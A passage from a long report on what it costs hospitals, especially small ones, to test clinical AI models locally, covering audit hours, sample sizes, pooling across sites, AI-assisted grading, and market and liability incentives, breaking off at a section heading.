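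On average, 40 of the 115 hours went on reworking code and presentations, and Lu and colleagues estimate that they could repeat the audit in 75 hours. The work was spread over eight to ten months because the team had to wait for replies, build working relationships and fit the audit around other duties. They think established procedures could shorten this to a few weeks.

The audit produced findings the hospital could use. On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 patients whom the doctors judged to be at risk. Among Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other", it flagged 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men among them. Stanford's own model flagged 70 of 79 at-risk patients on the same wards. But the comparison favours Stanford's model, because the doctors could see its flags and one doctor sometimes consulted them. Epic's scores for those wards also came from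 a single extraction, two to nine months before the doctors gave their answers, because the team could not retrieve the daily scores afterwards.

A small hospital should not budget for 115 hours based on this study. Stanford already had its patient records in a standard research format, a daily feed of who was in hospital, access to doctors' schedules and an employee with permission to extract Epic's scores, so the extraction took only an hour. Even with 27 authors, including informatics specialists, the team lost between a quarter and nearly half of its hospital labels when it tried to match them with predictions and patient details. The 115 hours also exclude most of the workflow study and all of the monitoring.

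### Six wider assessments

Stanford has since built a review that does cover those steps, and requires it for every AI system proposed for deployment there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh et al., 2024) describes the process, called FURM for "fair, useful and reliable models". In stage 1, the team decides whether the project is worth doing. They map the workflow, simulate how much good the model could do with the staff available, project the finances over several years and interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems. In stage 2, they work out how to install the model and who will be responsible for it. In stage 3, they plan a silent run, a live evaluation and the monitoring.

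The simulation is included because an accurate model is of little use if nobody can act on its results. One of the six projects was a model to find undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Adding nurses to follow up its alerts helped only until the specialists who saw patients next ran out of appointments.

Callahan and colleagues list the staff needed for this work, but don't give a price. Each assessment needs a coordinator from the data science team and contributions from clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators. The team can complete one stage a month if it works on two stages at a time, which implies that each stage takes about two months. A model that goes through all three stages therefore uses a quarter of the team's yearly capacity. When the paper was written, all six projects had completed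 Stage 1, and one had also completed Stages 2 and 3.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Projected finances | Moved towards launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from scans | about 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs outside support | No |
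| Detecting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving clinical notes and billing codes | about 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | about 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

Stanford's leaders decided against advancing the heart-attack tool because it would affect too few patients to justify the cost of implementing it. At a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, almost any clinical tool will affect similarly few patients. Stanford's leaders considered the cost of the whole project, including the evaluation, but the same reasoning applies to the evaluation alone.

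A financial review can also favour a model that is worse for patients. In the arterial disease project, a significant part of the projected margin came from testing patients the model had wrongly flagged. A hospital that is paid per test could earn more from a model that raises more false alarms, so someone outside the finance department needs to set the threshold for flagging patients.

Other hospitals can copy some of this process cheaply, because the simulation software is free to use and Stanford has published its templates. But the rest of Stage 1 depends on interviews and custom financial analysis, and Callahan and colleagues expect some institutions to find it harder to get help from their finance departments.

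### Where the $200,000 figure comes from

To justify assessing models before launch, Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one AI model into a workflow costs more than $200,000. The figure comes from Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017). *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* reports that validating an application for chronic kidney disease and integrating it into clinical work at Duke University's health system cost $217,138. The application identifies high-risk patients so that doctors can refer them to a kidney specialist.

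The sum therefore covers integration as well as testing, and a hospital has to pay for integration even if it never tests the model. It is also nearly a decade old and covers one application at one large academic health system. It is a reasonable warning about the cost of putting a model into use, but a poor estimate of the cost of a local evaluation.

Sendak and colleagues were more concerned about repeated work. They estimated that introducing the same application at every multi-hospital system in the country would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times the Duke bill, because each system would redo much of the development and validation. Hospitals could share some of that work, though each would still have to study its own workflow.

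*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a modest bill can be hard to pay. It puts total US health IT spending at about $46 billion, which has to cover record systems, imaging equipment, cybersecurity and salaries before any new AI product. A tool that writes clinical notes brings in no payment of its own, so its licence is a new cost to the IT budget. If the hospital also tests the tool, the money usually has to come from the same budget.

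### The same bill at two hospitals

Suppose that testing a model costs $100,000 in its first year, including the workflow study and some monitoring. That is well above the value of the hours in one Stanford setting and less than half of Duke's bill for validation and integration. A hospital with 40,000 admissions a year would pay $2.50 per admission, and one with 1,000 would pay $100. If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, testing a sepsis model would cost the large hospital $50 per sepsis patient and the small one $2,000.

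Cheaper testing lowers the cost per admission at both hospitals, but the small hospital's cost remains 40 times the large one's. At $11,500, the value of the hours in one Stanford setting, the test would cost 29 cents per admission at the large hospital and $11.50 at the small one. Spreading the $100,000 over five years would bring the annual cost per admission down to 50 cents and $20, but only if the model and the patients changed little enough for the result to remain reliable. Testing each additional model would add to the cost, though the second test should cost less than the first if it can use the same data.

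The small hospital might reasonably conclude that the test is not worth the money, because fewer patients would benefit from it. That is a good reason not to buy the model but a weaker reason to use it untested, because a patient whom a bad model misses is harmed just as much in a small hospital as in a large one.

The cost per admission also understates the difficulty. The 115 hours at Stanford amount to about three weeks' work. Many small hospitals could pay for that, but they may not have an employee who can write the queries, calculate calibration and recognise when the data are wrong. Those without one would have to hire someone for a few weeks at a time or pay a consultant to learn an unfamiliar record system.

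### Testing language models and agents

When a language model is evaluated, the expert grading can cost far more than the computing. Suppose a hospital wants to test software that drafts discharge letters. It collects 300 cases, and two clinicians each spend six minutes grading each draft. That is 60 hours of work, or $7,200 at an assumed $120 an hour. If the model processes 10,000 tokens (the short pieces of text by which suppliers usually charge) for each case, at $10 per million, the computing costs $30.

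An AI agent that works through a task in many steps uses far more computing. If it takes 50 steps and processes 10,000 tokens at each, computing for the same 300 cases costs $1,500. An agent may also act differently each time, so the hospital might run every case five times. Computing would then cost $7,500, but grading every result in the same way would cost $36,000. Grading could also take longer than this estimate assumes, because a clinician may need to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

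A hospital can reduce the grading bill by having another language model grade the drafts and asking clinicians to check a sample. If the clinicians graded one draft in five, their bill for the 300 letters would fall from $7,200 to $1,440. The hospital would first have to check that the model's grades match those of its own clinicians, which would take some of the expert time it was trying to save. It would also have to repeat at least part of the test when the supplier changed the underlying model.

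A local evaluation also involves more than grading answers. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an assessment of a system that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. The system's developers had checked its answers against prepared questions and used human reviewers for sensitive topics. But they had no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that the model reads, and no plan for handling AI incidents. Testing for such weaknesses takes different skills from grading advice about crops.

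Stanford's experience suggests that hospitals may do less evaluation before launching a language model than before launching a risk score. When the hospital considered using GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies to patients' messages, Callahan and colleagues did only the ethical part of their assessment before the pilot. They decided that the project did not need a simulation of its usefulness or a financial projection.

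AI agents can also do some of the testing work, and they should help most with coding. They can now write most of the code that an audit like Stanford's requires. Calculating sample sizes and processing and analysing the data took 188 of the 344 hours that Lu and colleagues recorded. If agents had done all of that work, the average for each setting would have fallen from 115 hours to about 52, which gives a rough upper limit on the saving.

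The real saving would be smaller, because some of those hours went on problems that required local knowledge. The Stanford team found two primary-care providers with hundreds of visits recorded on a single day, and the clinicians recognised this as a data error. An agent could have spotted the odd number, but someone who knew the clinic would still have had to explain it. Agents also do little to shorten the time needed to get permission, persuade doctors to supply labels or agree on what to do with the results. Even a partial saving could matter more to a small hospital without a programmer than to Stanford, though, because the agent would do the programming that nobody on its staff can do.

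### The case that cost is not the obstacle

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that cost does not explain the lack of tests. They work with Eticas, which audits AI systems, and their evidence comes mostly from governments and public services. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Latin America alone has 234 known public-sector algorithms. Yet in its own projects in these regions, Eticas found problems in every system it examined, using small teams and modest budgets.

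One of these projects comes close to a local evaluation at a single hospital. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. Eticas analysed 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the system's warnings about men were correct, compared with 39% of its warnings about women. The records already contained the outcomes, so nobody had to label the cases by hand.

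Other cases show that paying for a test is not enough. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but was denied access and could not finish. Eticas completed an audit of a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. The model had an AUC of 0.94, but at the alert threshold it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in 2020 and never released it. Budget priorities can also be an obstacle. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but only about $21 million of that, less than half of one percent, goes to oversight and governance.

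These examples show that access, publication and political will can stop an evaluation that someone can afford. They are weaker evidence that cost does not matter. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say their projects are inexpensive because they learned where to look and how to measure from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. A hospital testing its first model has no such experience. The Stanford team expected to save a third of its hours on a second attempt, but a small hospital that buys a new model every few years may have to start almost from the beginning each time.

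The projects also involved a cheaper kind of work than many local tests. Thirteen were what Galdon Clavell and Magaard call light-touch assessments, mostly of systems early in development. For a Ugandan project that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the advice included balancing the number of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing the data. This advice is useful, but auditors can give it without measuring the system's errors on hundreds of local cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that cost is not the obstacle, but they do not give a price for any of the projects, and as auditors they have an interest in persuading funders to require more audits.

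Their argument is also limited because they describe the gap as a funding problem. A development bank, aid agency or UN programme paid for every project they describe, and they think there would be more audits if funders required them and included the cost in their grants. That explanation fits a ministry that has a large budget for AI but nothing set aside for checking it. It also fits a large hospital, where the hours in one Stanford-style setting would cost less than 30 cents per admission. It fits a hospital with 1,000 admissions much less well, because requiring a test would not supply the analyst, database or experience that made the other tests cheap.

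The Stanford audit offers a little evidence on what staff see as the main barrier. Lu and colleagues asked ten people who help decide whether to use the models what stood in the way of routine audits. Eight named poor demographic data, six named poor general data quality and five named lack of access to data. They worked at a wealthy institution and their colleagues had just done the audit for them, so they had less reason than most to think about money. But poor data would weaken a test even if someone else paid for it. Lu and colleagues propose that hospitals include audits in the running cost of each care programme, as they already do with IT. A small hospital that did so would at least know the full price of a model before buying it, and could decline the model if it could not afford the test.

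## How many cases does a local test need, and what can a small site do with too few?

A small hospital that can afford a local test may still have too few patients for it. With 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 5%, it would see about 50 sepsis patients, and only those patients count towards a model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags. Brown and Davis write that rural sites may be unable to adapt or maintain models that others developed, because each site has few patients and probably lacks analysts.

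### Cases needed to measure sensitivity

If a test on 50 sepsis patients gives a sensitivity of 80%, the next 50 patients might give 70% or 90%. The following formula gives the number of true cases, n, that keeps this chance variation within a margin of w on either side:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

Here p is the expected sensitivity. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 in 100 tests of this size would estimate sensitivity to within w of the true value. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases. At a sepsis rate of 5%, a hospital needs about 4,920 admissions to find that many.

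| Aim | True cases | Admissions | Time at 40,000 a year | Time at 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 11 days | 15 months |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 6 weeks | 4.9 years |
| The same for a group that is a tenth of patients | 246 | 49,200 | 15 months | 49 years |

A bigger budget can't shorten the times in the last column. The small hospital could run the model on old records, but results from patients it treated five years ago may no longer hold, because the model's performance changes over time.

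In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) give the same calculation for sensitivity and suggest an interval no wider than 0.1 in total, which is the 5-point margin in the table. They also warn that the usual formula is unreliable with few cases or with results close to 0% or 100%. If a model catches 10 out of 10 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 10 cases can't prove that the model is perfect. A better method adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating the interval, which in this example then runs from about two-thirds to 100%.

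A small hospital can measure false alarms much sooner. Suppose the model flags 20% of admissions and a fifth of the flags are right. The hospital again needs 246 cases for a 5-point margin, but here the cases are flagged patients, so it will have enough after 1,230 admissions, or about 15 months. It also only has to read the charts of flagged patients, whereas to measure sensitivity it has to search the other 80% of admissions for cases the model missed.

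Language-model products are easier to test in one respect, because every discharge letter they write is a case. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a year could collect 246 letters in three months and estimate the share that its clinicians find acceptable. But dangerous errors may be rare, and the hospital would then have too few letters to estimate their rate well. If clinicians find none in 300 letters, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten dangerous letters a year at this hospital.

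### Cases needed to validate a risk model

Sensitivity describes a model at one threshold. If staff will read the score as a probability, the hospital also has to check calibration, which usually takes more patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the number of patients needed for each measure and then take the largest. Its example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with Covid will deteriorate, as 43% did. Estimating the AUC required 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope (which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme) required 949, of whom about 408 would deteriorate.

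Researchers have often used a rule of thumb of 100 or 200 events instead. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A hospital that ran one of those tests could easily have rejected a good model. With 949 patients per test, the observed rates at most risk levels varied by 5 to 15 percentage points.

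Rarer outcomes require far more patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* applies the method of Riley and colleagues to a planned model of complications after ovarian cancer surgery. With an AUC of 0.7, validation would need 416 patients for an outcome that affects half of them, 1,538 for one that affects a fifth, and 18,839 for death, which affects 2%. The same formula gives about 7,300 patients for an outcome that affects 5%, or more than seven years of admissions at the small hospital.

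### Deciding with fewer cases

A hospital may not need a precise figure if it only has to decide whether to use the model. It can compare its options by net benefit, which is the number of true cases caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to the value of one caught case. If a hospital considers one caught sepsis case worth ten false alarms, and 50 of every 1,000 admissions have sepsis, a model that catches 40 cases and raises 160 false alarms has a net benefit of 40 − 16 = 24 per 1,000 admissions. Treating everyone as a sepsis case would score 50 − 95 = −45, and flagging nobody would score 0. With the same number of false alarms, the model would still score 20 − 16 = 4 if it caught only 20 cases, so the hospital can make this decision without knowing the sensitivity to within 5 points.

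In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients such a decision requires. They used the same Covid model and imagined that London wanted to test it after eight other regions had reported results. London would need 306 patients for a 90% chance of identifying the best option, and 1,181 for a 90% chance of measuring the calibration slope precisely enough. They chose 522 because increasing the sample from there to 1,181 would raise the expected net benefit by only 8.8%.

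A small hospital should not adopt 306 patients as its target. At a rate of 43%, that sample would include about 131 patients who deteriorated, more than twice the number of sepsis patients the small hospital sees in a year. The required sample also grows when the options are close, since a small error could then reverse the choice.

### Partial pooling with other hospitals

Sadatsafavi and colleagues used the other regions' results to plan the London test, but assumed that the analysts would then rely on London's data alone. This is common practice, though they question it. The other regions' results provided as much information about how often patients deteriorate as a sample of about 280 patients would have.

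Partial pooling keeps such information by averaging the local result with the mean of a network of hospitals:

estimate = k × local result + (1 − k) × network mean

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight k lies between 0 and 1. The spread between sites, τ, is the standard deviation of the model's true sensitivity across hospitals. The sampling variance, σ², measures how far chance could move the local result, and for a sensitivity it is p(1 − p)/n. When a hospital has many cases, σ² is small, so k is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the hospital's own result. If hospitals barely differ, τ is small and the estimate is mostly the network mean.

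Suppose the model caught 33 of 50 cases at the small hospital, or 66%, while the network mean is 80%. The sampling variance is 0.66 × 0.34 / 50, or about 0.0045. The table shows the result for two values of τ. Its margins leave out the uncertainty in τ and the network mean, so the real margins would be wider.

| | Weight on local result | Estimated sensitivity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local result alone | 1.00 | 66% | ±13 points |
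| Sites differ a lot (τ = 0.08) | 0.59 | 72% | ±10 points |
| Sites differ little (τ = 0.03) | 0.17 | 78% | ±5 points |

The same 33 patients can therefore support a sensitivity of 72% or 78%, depending on a number that the hospital cannot measure by itself. The network has to estimate τ from its members' results, and with only five or six members the estimate will be rough. (The members can supply these results without sharing patient records, through federated evaluation.)

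Partial pooling also assumes exchangeability, meaning that nobody has a reason in advance to expect this hospital to differ from the others. Sadatsafavi and colleagues considered this assumption defensible for regions of the United Kingdom. It is harder to defend for a remote hospital that joins a network of university hospitals. If the model actually caught only 60% of cases there, partial pooling with τ at 0.03 would estimate about 77% on average, with a narrow margin of error that would make the wrong figure look reliable. The hospital should therefore always report its own result beside the pooled one.

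Results from other hospitals are a safer guide to how well a model will rank a small hospital's patients than to whether its probabilities will be right there. From the eight regions' results, Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated that the Covid model's AUC, which measures ranking, would probably lie between 0.746 and 0.775 in a new region. The gap between average observed and predicted risk, where 0 is perfect, would probably lie between −0.25 and 0.24. *PRISM* (2026) found a similar contrast in AI models that read tissue images, across 20 pairings of a source hospital, which supplied the training labels, with a receiving hospital, which was given the model. Average calibration error varied about twice as much between receiving hospitals as between source hospitals, while the AUC varied little in either case.

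Relying on another site's sensitivity at a fixed threshold is also risky. The health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases, so their sensitivities at any shared threshold would have differed widely.

### Reweighting by patient mix

If hospitals differ mainly in which patients they treat, an analyst can adjust the outside results to match the local patients. Suppose a model catches 90% of sepsis cases in patients under 65 and 75% in older patients. A network with equal numbers of sepsis patients in each group would report 82.5%. A rural hospital where 80% of sepsis patients are older should expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 75%, or 78%. When patients differ in many characteristics, the analyst gives each outside patient a weight that reflects how common such patients are locally.

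Weighting outside cases to match local patients works only if the model performs equally well on similar patients at both places. It fails if the rural hospital orders fewer blood tests, because the model then has less information about a patient there than about one of the same age and condition elsewhere. It also works poorly when the outside data contain few patients of the local kind. If 80% of local cases are of a kind that makes up 5% of a network's 1,000 cases, the weighted data are about as informative as 78 cases.

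Missing outcomes make it harder to adjust for differences in patient mix. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trained a model on intensive-care data from one hospital and estimated how it would perform at three others. The outcome was known only for patients whose doctors had ordered the relevant laboratory test. The study found that when patient mix differs and outcomes are missing, correcting for only one of these problems can misstate performance, and so can a simple combination of the two corrections. Without the untested patients' outcomes, the researchers could compare the estimates with one another but not with the model's true performance.

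### Combining human labels with AI labels

A hospital may have enough cases but too few clinicians to label them. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from an AI model:

estimate = average AI label on the unlabelled cases + average of (human label − AI label) on the labelled cases

The second term corrects for an AI grader that accepts too many or too few cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 discharge letters and its clinicians grade 100 of them, chosen at random. They accept 80. The AI grader accepts 88 of the same 100 and 90% of the other 900. Its acceptance rate on the shared letters is 8 points higher than the clinicians', so we subtract 8 points from 90% and estimate that 82% of the letters are acceptable.

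The gain in precision is modest. If the clinicians and the AI grader disagreed on 12 of the 100 letters, the margin of error falls from about 8 points to about 7, as if the clinicians had graded about 30 more letters. Before starting, a hospital can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to estimate how many human labels it needs for a given quality of AI labels. If the AI labels carry no information, it needs as many human labels as it would without them.

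The human-labelled cases have to be a random sample from the same patients as the other cases. If clinicians grade only the letters from one ward, the correction applies only to that ward. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that when clinicians choose the letters at random, the estimate is right on average even if the AI grader is biased.

With very few human labels, a method that is right on average can still give an estimate that is far off. PPI++, a popular version of the method, uses the human labels to decide how much weight to give the AI labels. Its developers' claim that it always improves on the human labels alone holds only for large samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch*. For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ improves on n human labels only if the correlation between human and AI labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24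 with 20 human labels and 0.14 with 50. Most useful AI graders should exceed that threshold, but PPI++ can also give confidence intervals that are too narrow. With 20 labels from a dataset on protein structures and a strong correlation of 0.81, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the human labels alone. Splitting the human labels into two halves avoids this problem but raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 labels.

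### How far AI graders can replace clinicians

Better AI labels would save clinicians more time, but only up to a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the grader is no more accurate at judging answers than the tested model is at giving them. In their experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on chatbot answers, the saving was usually smaller, and it exceeded half only when the grader was better than the model it graded.

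The AI models in those experiments are now old, but the proof does not depend on them. It also shows that the limit is looser when the grader is more accurate than the tested model. A grader that makes half as many mistakes could in principle cut the number of human labels needed by three-quarters. A hospital may have such a grader if it uses one of the strongest current models to grade a cheaper product, or if the grader only has to check a letter against the patient's record, which can be easier than writing the letter.

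Hospitals often justify an AI grader by how often it agrees with clinicians, which can be misleading. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 90% agreement can still overstate or understate the average score by 10 points, so it could report that 90% of letters are acceptable when the true share is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimate how often the grader passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. These rates can differ between kinds of output. For example, if a clinic's patients write in several languages, a grader that is reliable in English may be less reliable in Somali.

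*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, 2026) describes a method that can help with small groups of patients. It corrects the AI labels with the help of human labels from related groups or questions. In a test that included an audit of language models' answers about the 2024 US election, the method gave substantially narrower intervals when labels were scarce. The groups need to have something in common. If the grader makes different kinds of mistakes in each language, labels in one language will add little to the evidence about another.

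### Choosing which cases to label

Choosing charts at random wastes effort when true cases are rare. If 50 of 1,000 admissions involve sepsis, a clinician who reads 100 random charts will find about five cases. If the model flags 200 admissions, including 40 of the 50 with sepsis, reading all 200 of those charts and a random sample of the other 800 is more efficient.

The cases the model missed are hard to count. There are ten among the 800, so a sample of 200 charts would contain two or three on average. If the sample contained one, the hospital would estimate four missed cases in all and a sensitivity of 91%. If it contained four, the estimates would be 16 missed cases and 71%. The hospital could sample more heavily from patients who scored just below the threshold, which helps if most missed cases are there, but not if the model gave low scores to patients whose laboratory results never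 arrived.

The tester has to record each chart's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. A clinician who picks charts that look interesting will find errors but cannot calculate an error rate from them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods require the tester to fix the selection rule in advance, although some newer ones allow the choice to depend on results so far. Even when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately from different kinds of cases, AI labels rarely more than doubled the value of the human ones for leading models.

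### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without local labels. If an imaging model is 90% confident in each of 100 diagnoses and its confidence is well calibrated, about 90 should be right. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) develops this idea for hospitals that use different scanners or scanning protocols from the developer's and may have no expert to label the images.

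The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's calibration at the new hospital, which is one of the things most likely to change. *PRISM* tested a common repair, in which developers adjust the model's confidence using data from the source hospital. When the hospitals used the same definition of the label, the repair worsened calibration at the new hospital in 16% of combinations. In an earlier set of pairs without a shared definition, it did so in 61%.

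Another approach is to compare the results of several models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that runs five other models beside a commercial product for detecting brain bleeds and warns the radiologist when their results differ from the product's. The method is practical for buyers because it requires no access to the inside of the product. But all the models can give the same wrong answer, especially if they receive the same poor image. Stanford HAI notes that flawed data and bad image quality can undermine performance in ways that a measure of uncertainty does not cover.

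A hospital choosing between products may need only a ranking. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks chest X-ray models for a new site using labelled images from elsewhere and unlabelled local ones. But the top-ranked model may still be too poor to use, and the paper calls estimating performance on unlabelled data an open problem. For now, these methods are better suited to deciding which cases a clinician should check than to replacing the check.

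### What a hospital cannot borrow

A hospital needs local information to set the alert threshold, because the right threshold depends on how many of its patients have the condition, how the model's scores are spread locally and how many alerts its staff can answer. Whittle and colleagues add that a threshold chosen by a purely statistical rule can vary between samples from the same population. The hospital can work out part of the answer without labels, by counting the alerts that each threshold would produce.

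How staff respond to alerts also varies by site. Nurses at one hospital may have a rapid-response team to call, while at another a single nurse covers the ward at night. An equally accurate alert can lead to treatment within minutes at the first hospital and no response at the second.

Results from elsewhere cannot reveal faults in the local data. A laboratory may send results in different units, a clock may be an hour off, or an interface may drop one blood test. Pooling makes such faults harder to see because it pulls a bad local result towards the network average. A hospital needs far fewer cases to find a common fault than to measure sensitivity. If a fault affects 5% of patients, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

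### A minimal local check

A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year could run a basic check of a sepsis model by reading about 130 charts. At ten minutes each, that is about 22 hours of a clinician's time, plus the work of extracting the scores.

1. Choose 60 recent patients at random and compare the data that the software received with their charts, looking for missing results, wrong units and wrong times. Fix any faults before going further.
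2. Run the software for three months with the scores hidden from staff. Count the alerts that several thresholds would have produced, and ask the nurses who would have to respond how many they could handle on each shift. Choose the threshold on that basis.
3. Read the charts of the patients who would have triggered an alert, about 50 if the model flags a fifth of admissions. Record how many had sepsis and whether the alert came before staff had begun treatment.
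4. Find 20 patients who had sepsis, using diagnosis codes, blood cultures and transfers to intensive care rather than the model's own alerts. Count how many the model flagged in time. Three months of admissions will contain only about 12 such patients, so the hospital will need a longer silent run or some older records.

Suppose the developer reports a sensitivity of 80% and the hospital decides to reject the model if it catches 11 or fewer of the 20. A model that really catches 80% would fail this test about once in 100 times. One that catches a third of cases, as Epic's first model did in Michigan, would fail it about 99 times in 100. But a model that catches 60% would pass about six times in ten, so the test detects only large failures. The test also cannot show whether the model works equally well for different groups, because a group that makes up a tenth of patients would contribute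 about two of the 20 cases.

If the model passes, the hospital can pool its result with those of similar hospitals, report both its own result and the pooled one, and start using the software. Staff should then record what they did about each alert, because treatment after an alert can change the outcome that later tests rely on. The hospital can add about 50 sepsis cases a year to its test. After five years it would have the 246 it needed at the start, provided that neither the software nor the way staff record data had changed.

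## Why does the market not supply local tests, and who should have the duty to run them?

A small hospital can do a basic check of a sepsis model with about 22 hours of a clinician's time and some help with the data. Developers could include this check with the product, or outside firms could sell it. Economic theory suggests several reasons why a market would still supply too few local tests, though the evidence for some of them is thin.

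### What the developer and the buyer know

The developer knows which patients' records it used to build the model, how it defined the outcome and where the model did badly, but the buyer may see little more than an AUC. Buyers who cannot tell a good model from a poor one will not pay extra for the good one, so developers have less reason to spend money on quality. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. Epic's first sepsis model may be an example, because a hospital that saw only its AUC could not have known how Epic had dated the onset of sepsis.

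A federal rule has narrowed this gap since January 2025 by requiring developers of certified record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, which population it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The government is now withdrawing that requirement.

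The developer also lacks information that the buyer has, such as how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts or how many nurses work at night. Even with full disclosure, neither party would know how the model performs at a particular hospital until someone ran it there.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose ten similar hospitals are considering the same model. A thorough test costs $100,000, and the result is worth $25,000 to each of them. The test is worth $250,000 to the group, but no hospital will pay for it alone, and each would do best if another paid and published the result. Economists call this free riding. Michigan's test of the Epic model is a real example, since every other Epic customer could read the result. University researchers have an incentive to run such tests because publications advance their careers. Staff at a critical access hospital seldom have that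 incentive, which may be one reason most published tests come from academic centres.

Free riding explains only part of the shortage, because some test results are useful only to the hospital that runs the test. If a laboratory sends results to a hospital's software in the wrong units, tests at other hospitals will not reveal the fault. The hospital may still not look for it, because the hospital pays for the test while patients bear most of the harm from missed cases. Many hospitals do pay, and 82% of those with predictive AI report some accuracy testing. This is consistent with the economic argument, which implies that hospitals will test too little rather than not at all.

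Developers have little to gain from testing at small sites. Suppose a 25-bed hospital pays $20,000 a year for a model, and testing it there costs $11,500, the value of the hours spent on testing in one Stanford setting. A developer that paid for the test would spend more than half of the hospital's annual fee, compared with about 1.4% of the fee from a customer that pays $800,000 a year. The developer would probably keep the hospital as a customer without the test, and if the model failed, it might lose the sale and other customers might hear about it.

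Most of the evidence for this step is indirect. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies relevant to AI governance in US hospitals. It reports that the incentives for rapid adoption often conflict with careful validation, but this claim rests on an interpretation of past failures rather than a measurement of what developers gain or lose by testing.

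Reputation can also push developers the other way. Epic released its second sepsis model the year after Michigan published its result, and the new version performs better. The timing does not prove that bad publicity caused the change, but a developer has good reason to respond when a large customer publishes a failure. A failure at a hospital with 50 sepsis patients a year would be hard to distinguish from bad luck, and probably nobody would publish it.

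### Contracts and liability

A hospital may need the developer's permission to run a model silently before buying it, to export the scores or to publish the results. Contracts between hospitals and developers are seldom public, so it is hard to say how often they forbid these activities. Institutions that commission an audit can also withhold the report, as happened in one of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's cases.

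There is somewhat more evidence on liability. A developer that had to pay for its model's failures would have a stronger reason to look for them, but the law often leaves much of the responsibility with the deployer. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says the federal non-discrimination rule for health care makes the users of AI legally responsible for managing its risks.

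Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, courts will divide fault for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer according to each one's share of responsibility. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. The act also voids contract clauses that make one party cover damages for the other's discrimination. Legislators probably banned such clauses because they had seen or expected them, but the ban doesn't show how common they are.

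In principle, liability gives deployers a reason to test, but it may discourage a small hospital from testing. A bad result on file could later serve as evidence that the hospital knew about the problem, and the hospital may have no means of fixing the model.

### What hospitals, device makers and patients told the FDA

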